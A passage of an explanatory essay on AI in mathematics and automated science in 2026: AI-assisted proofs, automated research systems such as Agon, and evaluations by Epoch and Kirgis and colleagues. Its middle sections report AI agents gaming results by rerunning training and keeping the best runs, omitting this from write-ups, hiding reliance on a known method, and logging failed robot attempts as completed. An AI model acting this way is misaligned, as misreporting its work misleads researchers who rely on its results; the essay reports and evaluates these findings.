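Mathematicians also used AI to understand the proof. Within days, according to McBurnett, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic worked with Claude to cut it to about 300,000 lines. Rubinstein directed three AI systems to write a 265-page guide, which relies on thirteen statements it doesn't prove. The company Axiom extended the method to a wider family of number systems, assuming three published theorems. In each case, people decided what needed explaining or extending, but AI did some of the explaining.

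It may take much longer to establish whether the proof contains a new concept. In March, Tao had said that people prize problems like this one partly because they are "pretty sure a new type of mathematics has to be created" to solve them, or at least a new connection between two fields. Bessis made the same assumption when he described a solved conjecture as evidence of a good definition. Alpöge draws nearly the opposite lesson from his own proof. He said that mathematicians still lack the right concepts, and that real difficulty is a sign of a poor set-up. If he is right, Claude reached the theorem by brute technical skill where a person would have had to invent a new concept, and that concept is still missing.

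### How AI proves Euclid

*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) suggests one reason why AI proofs are hard to read. The researchers had three models re-prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*, allowing each proof to cite only Euclid's definitions, his basic assumptions and earlier propositions. They then compared the models' citations with those in Thomas Heath's standard English translation.

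They measured the overlap by dividing the number of citations that two proofs share by the number that appear in either. If one proof cites propositions 1, 2 and 3 and another cites 2, 3 and 4, the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. Separate runs of Claude Opus 4.6 had an average overlap of about 0.68 with each other, but only 0.37 with Heath. About 40 per cent of the model's citations went to definitions and basic assumptions, compared with 13 per cent of Heath's.

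Proposition 18 of Book V is an extreme case. The proposition is that if *a* is to *b* as *c* is to *d*, then *a* + *b* is to *b* as *c* + *d* is to *d*. The proof in Heath's text is by contradiction and uses three earlier theorems. The AI proof starts from the definition of proportion, and the two proofs have no citations in common. The researchers call this habit building from the ground up.

Part of the difference arises because Heath's text often leaves basic steps uncited, since readers can fill them in. In about two thirds of the propositions, the Opus proof followed the same path as his at a different level of detail. It took a different path in 27 per cent, compared with only 7 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1 and 35 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, so the models hardly share a single style. Two runs of the same model would also be expected to resemble each other. But all the models drew on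 earlier material than Heath's text did, even when the researchers counted only citations of earlier propositions, and telling GPT-6 Astra to prefer later, more developed results made almost no difference.

Mathematicians name a theorem partly to avoid repeating its proof in their heads. A model that can rebuild the steps each time gains less from this shortcut. It may also have less need to look for good concepts, which are similar shortcuts. However, the study tested only how models use Euclid's results, not whether they can devise their own.

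### Tsimerman's forecast and the problem of famous problems

At the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026, Tsimerman received a Fields Medal and announced that he was temporarily leaving mathematics to work for Google DeepMind. Freiberger and Thomas (2026) report in *ICM 2026* that he ended his prize lecture by suggesting that AI will be superhuman at mathematics within a few years, and will propose conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs. He thought that some version of present-day mathematics would be lost, and that it was all right to grieve for it. Gowers had already guessed, in a footnote to his remarks on the unit distance problem, that AI would become good at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions.

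Other speakers at the congress stressed what they thought would stay human. Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, said that people prove things because those things are interesting, and that things are interesting because they have a story. Geordie Williamson, who has used AI to build intuition in his research, said that mathematics is about adding to human understanding. Both claims are compatible with Tsimerman's, since people might still do mathematics to understand it even if a machine could write excellent definitions.

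Moradifam disagrees with Tsimerman more directly. He thinks that recognising which questions matter and which structures are meaningful will remain human, because such judgements come from taste, experience and the shared culture of a field. He is right that a community decides for itself what to care about. He also describes these judgements as difficult to automate, but models can evidently learn at least part of a field's taste from its records. OpenAI sided with Moradifam at the end of its announcement of the unit distance result, writing that "People choose the problems that matter".

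The results of 2026 do little to decide between the two forecasts, because people had already agreed that the famous problems were important. Mathematicians have spent a century deriving what would follow if the Riemann hypothesis were true, for example, and a foundation has offered a million dollars for a proof. Pagel's count has the same limitation, since it includes a problem only after people have made it famous. Even if AI solved every problem on the list, that would not show that it can identify important problems itself.

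A better test would be whether mathematicians take up a question that a system posed or a definition that it introduced. One case partly meets this test. In August 2026 Anthropic asked an internal version of Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it produced a result on a related question. Since the 1940s mathematicians have known how to prove that at least a certain share of the zeta function's zeros lies on Riemann's line. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that Claude raised the proven share from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent, which Anthropic called an "unintended byproduct". Claude also offered to write a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check the work. Like many researchers, Claude had moved from a question it couldn't answer to one it could, but mathematicians had already posed the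 second question too.

In an earlier case, which Moradifam describes, mathematicians used a clue from a network to define a new quantity. In 2021 DeepMind trained the network to predict one property of knots from others, and its success showed that algebra and geometry were connected in a way mathematicians hadn't noticed. They found that the predictions depended mostly on three geometric measurements, combined these into a quantity they named the natural slope, and proved a theorem about it. Jiang and colleagues, whose survey has Tao among its senior authors, still list generating conjectures and concepts as a priority for future work, separate from proving theorems.

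In a narrow sense, AI already introduces many definitions. Rubinstein's second checker went through 1,484,729 definitions and statements on which the proof of the Riemann hypothesis depends. Many come from the standard library, but Claude and Alpöge added a vast number of their own. For one of these to count as a conceptual innovation, mathematicians would have to single it out and restate older questions in its terms. Somebody, or some system, has to judge which ones deserve this. Alpöge, who wrote "I bet most is unnecessary in the end," doesn't expect many to qualify.

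## Whether machines can run open-ended research

A mathematician who wants a proof can state exactly what she is looking for, and a computer can check the answer. In open-ended research, somebody must turn a vague interest into a question, decide what evidence would answer it, and interpret results that no program can mark right or wrong. Adam, the yeast robot, did not have to do this work because its designers had fixed the form of every hypothesis. By 2026 several groups were building AI scientists, systems of AI agents meant to carry a project from question to written result, and other researchers had begun to test them.

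### How an AI scientist works

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) describes the best-known automated research system, the AI Scientist, which proposes ideas, writes code, runs experiments, writes a paper and then reviews it. Most later systems follow the same sequence. *AGON* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger system, Agon, in enough detail to show where people step in.

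| Stage | What Agon's agents do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Can scan blogs and social media and draft topics | Write the topic, or approve a draft |
| Literature | Read 400 to 2,000 papers and summarise each | Nothing routinely |
| Idea | Propose ideas, score them and revise them | Set the standards for scoring |
| Proposal | Turn the best ideas into plans for experiments | Nothing routinely |
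| Experiment | Plan, write code, run it and audit the results | Settle major scientific questions that the agents can't |
| Paper | Write, draw figures and answer hostile reviews | Can block the paper, or any earlier stage |

A scientist can give Agon a topic as short as one paragraph and one paper. Agon then pairs each agent that produces something with a second agent that tries to find fault with it, and the second agent uses a different company's model if possible. The agents read many papers to avoid what Sun and colleagues call the "101st-paper trap", in which anyone who has read a hundred papers in a field tends to think of an idea that is already in the next one.

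Agon scores each idea separately on how likely it is to work and how much it would matter if it did. An unlikely idea with exceptional impact gets 6 out of 9, the same as a likely idea with medium impact. Sun and colleagues added this rule because the reviewing agents kept rejecting risky ideas. An idea that scores 8 must go through at least six versions, while one that scores 3 can stop after the first.

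Agon's agents wrote all the experimental code for projects in more than ten fields. They were less reliable at judging writing. In one test, AI reviewers built on several companies' models gave high marks to a draft that people found absurd from its first sentence. Agon now alternates between revising a paper to raise the AI reviewers' marks and checking that it still reads like something a scientist would write.

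### Reinventing a training method

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested whether agents could make a discovery that people had recently made. It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method for the last phase of training a language model and asked them to invent a better one. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on a graphics chip and no internet access. Epoch compared the results with SDPO, a method from a paper that neither model had seen. Roughly, a model trained with SDPO is given feedback on its failed attempt, such as an error message, and learns to answer as it would have with that feedback.

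Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, apparently by copying older methods. But it slowed training, and at equal training times it achieved only 15 per cent. Owen (2026) puts Fable 5's figure at 2 per cent.

Fable 5 and Sol both made their results look better than they were by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best. If a score varies by about one point from run to run, the best of twenty identical runs will on average be nearly two points above the mean, even if the method does nothing. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up. Sol's write-up didn't mention them.

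Newer models did better, but they had probably read the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It never mentioned the method, although it had searched the code it was given for that name. Its success is therefore weak evidence that it could have invented SDPO. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results, and Fable 5 fell short even when Epoch gave it the paper. So the models had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as coming up with one.

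The comparison sets a high bar for the models because Epoch chose SDPO knowing it had worked, and most human attempts to improve on a strong method presumably fail. A group of researchers with the same starting point and computing time might also have found nothing. Epoch tested only one method, so the result can't show how often an AI system would succeed where a typical researcher would.

### Two unpublished papers

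Getting a paper into a conference is weak evidence that a system can do research. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers, it found that a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers it accepted. Developers can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. The AI Scientist's developers submitted three papers to a workshop that accepted 70 per cent of submissions, and one was accepted. At that rate, an average entrant would have expected about two acceptances.

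In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked the researchers behind two unpublished papers to supply each paper's central question and then grade the agents' answers as if reviewing for a conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how a model that makes predictions from tables could detect that new data no longer resembled the old. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credit for computing.

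The researchers scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. But the agents had done all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

Both researchers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early ones, although Li blamed weak ideas for most of the gap between human and AI-written economics papers. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small sets of artificial or hand-picked data and dropped them when the tests failed. They began with their most ambitious idea, so each hasty rejection left them with a duller one. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. The other gave up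 all its ideas within 14 hours and then argued that no such detector could exist, which Viet Nguyen, who had set the question, called "a huge leap".

The agents could ask another AI agent to review their drafts. It wrote fifteen reviews and never recommended acceptance, often for the same reasons the researchers later gave. The agents responded by adding caveats, and they stopped with more than half their model budget unspent.

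Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that a machine had written the answers to questions they had already answered themselves. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. The answers were poor enough that these biases probably didn't change the verdicts. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and other software, Sol found more realistic data but made most of the same mistakes, and it spent its whole budget in just over two days.

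Unlike Epoch, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. Their agents started with exciting claims and honestly withdrew them. This may be because only Epoch's tasks gave agents a score to raise.

### Faster laboratories and a forecast for 2027

AI companies report that their models already speed up their research. OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol ran the last phase of training for a smaller model, Luna, saving its researchers several weeks. According to The Decoder, the amount of text models produced per OpenAI researcher more than doubled when the researchers got GPT-5.6, and Anthropic said in June that people were making fewer than one in ten of the decisions about direction.

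These figures are hard to interpret. More text doesn't necessarily mean more progress. A count of decisions gives the choice of a project the same weight as each choice of which experiment to run next, and a project has perhaps hundreds of those. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI rated Sol below its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

Some forecasters expect AI to do far more than speed up research. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in 2025, AI systems overtake the best human AI researchers in 2027, though some of its authors thought a later date more likely.

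All of this is consistent with the two failed tests, in which the agents had to make the important choices themselves. Suppose researchers spend 80 per cent of a project's time on engineering and 20 per cent on deciding what to do. If agents make the engineering ten times as fast, the project takes 28 per cent as long, and the laboratory can finish about three and a half times as many projects while people still make every important choice.

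AI research also has many goals that a program can score. Kirgis and colleagues cite cases in which agents beat human experts at training a small language model quickly. Agents could therefore speed up much of a laboratory's work while remaining poor at research that has no score. The tests may also understate what the laboratories' systems can do. Kirgis and colleagues point out that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. This may have lowered its result in Epoch's test.

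For the forecast to come true, AI systems must do more than deliver the reported speed-up. To replace the best researchers, they must be able to abandon a bad project and think of a better one, which the tested agents couldn't do in the summer of 2026. They would have to gain this ability within about a year to meet the forecast date. Forecasters greatly underestimated AI in mathematics, but developers there could use automatic checks on proofs to train their models. If skills learned on such problems carry over to problems without automatic checks, 2027 is plausible. Otherwise, laboratories could keep getting faster but still need their researchers.

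### The CRISPR-like enzyme system

In September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that its Claude agents had found an enzyme system with repeats similar to those of CRISPR. CRISPR, the gene-editing tool, began when biologists noticed odd repeated stretches of DNA in bacteria.

About 950 AI agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026) reports that they identified 3,500 candidate systems involving reverse transcriptases (enzymes that copy RNA into DNA) and narrowed them to 20 for further study. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, adds that one agent spotted the repeated DNA sequences "by eye".

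*When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?*, in MIT Technology Review, explains that the enzyme was already known and that Anthropic's claim of novelty concerned the repeats around it. Nobody knew what the system did. The article quotes a biologist's widely shared complaint that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part. A biologist must then work out what the enzyme does and whether anyone can use it.

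The repeats may not have been new either. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). He didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought a more likely explanation was that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic replied that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists couldn't read them (The Irish Times, 2026, *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*).

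If Anthropic is right about this, two groups found the same pattern independently, which makes it more likely to be real but makes the agents' discovery less impressive. The dispute over guidance is harder to settle. Anthropic wrote that Claude worked "with only high-level direction from our scientists", but the same announcement describes a way of doing biology in which agents and people collaborate at every step. "High-level direction" could mean telling the agents to look for something odd, or it could mean telling them to look for repeats near reverse transcriptases, which would remove most of the search. Anthropic could show which it meant by publishing its instructions and the agents' logs, as Kirgis and colleagues did for one of their two projects.

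Anthropic had been clearer about who did what in an earlier project. *Claude accelerates protein design* explains that the company's staff chose 15 target molecules, most of them standard test cases, and that Claude then designed proteins to bind to them, with little further help. More than 20 per cent of the designs worked, though for some targets none did. Claude evidently did most of the design work, but it didn't choose the question.

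### Missing data, missing feedback or missing ability

In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that people choose the problems AI scientists work on. In the search for solid materials to replace the liquid in batteries, for example, a program can propose materials that conduct lithium well or that factories can make cheaply, but somebody has already decided whether conductivity or manufacturing cost is holding batteries back. They think larger models alone won't fix this, and they want developers to train models on public reviews of research proposals, which record how experts judged a question before anyone knew the answer. They therefore treat the limit partly as a lack of data. Agon can draft topics from online discussions, but a scientist still approves them, and more data would not settle who should have that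 role.

Some of what a laboratory knows is never published. Chemists learn which published recipes need an adjustment that the paper doesn't mention, and they drop materials that don't work without reporting the failure. This looks like missing data, and there is good evidence that supplying it helps. In 2016 Raccuglia and colleagues trained a model on unpublished failed attempts to make certain compounds, and it predicted the right conditions better than experienced chemists. Bisht and colleagues suggest a public register in which AI scientists would record every hypothesis before testing it, so that later models could learn from the failures. Published data can also mislead agents. Anthropic warns that agents may mistake part of a genome for the whole because biological databases label records inconsistently, and it wants databases that agents can use more reliably.

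AI scientists may also all propose similar ideas. Bisht and colleagues gave 12 leading models about a hundred papers and asked them for new hypotheses that would extend each one. They then calculated how many distinct ideas the answers contained, on a scale where ten identical ideas would count as 1 and ten unrelated ones as 10. For papers on materials, ten hypotheses from one model counted as 2.9, and ten from ten different models counted as only 3.6. This suggests that Agon gains little variety by using several companies' models. It doesn't show that models are less original than people, because ten scientists who had read the same paper might overlap too. Bisht and colleagues attribute the similarity to the feedback that models get in training, which rewards answers that human raters find familiar. If so, developers could reward variety instead, and some have begun to experiment with this.

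Sun and colleagues list 22 ways in which Agon failed and the least that would fix each. People had to help with 16.

| Least that fixes the failure | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A better prompt or a check by another agent | 6 | Waiting five hours to look at a job that crashed after five seconds |
| A standing instruction from a person | 4 | Comparing models tested under different conditions |
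| A new instruction from a person each time | 7 | Announcing a breakthrough after five trial runs |
| A person watching throughout | 5 | Not noticing that a robot never touched its target |

The robot failed to touch its target in 1,280 attempts, and the agents recorded each attempt as completed normally. In another case, the sign of a reward had been reversed, so a search program kept expanding the worst option. The agents invented a plausible explanation without ever looking at the reward. They had access to the evidence in both cases, so they seem to have lacked ability rather than data or feedback.

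The list is imprecise. Sun and colleagues don't say how often each failure occurred. They say in one place that another agent could fix the problem of giving up too early, and elsewhere that no current method can. They expect better models to remove some of the failures. One agent spotted the DNA repeats, which suggests that models can already notice some anomalies, at least when asked to look.

Agents' tendency to stick with a failing project also seems to reflect a lack of ability, because those that Kirgis and colleagues tested had plenty of data, time and criticism. Bisht and colleagues cite a study of more than 25,000 runs in which agents ignored evidence in 68 per cent of cases and revised their conclusions after a refutation in only 26 per cent. The choice of model explained far more of the variation in success than the surrounding software did, which suggests that adding another reviewing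 agent won't help much.

But models may lack the ability because developers have had no good way to train it. They would need a reviewer that can reliably tell good research from bad, and it isn't clear that they have one. The AI reviewer rejected both of the bad papers, but a reviewer that rejects everything would have done the same. Until someone tests such reviewers on good papers too, nobody can say whether training on their verdicts would teach a model when to start again. In a newer test, from November 2026, five models still missed the target on a set of 25 machine-learning projects that required them to devise their own experiments and measures of success, according to Radar Digital's *FrontierML*. They had only 12 hours, though, so the result is weak evidence about whether they would have changed course with more time.
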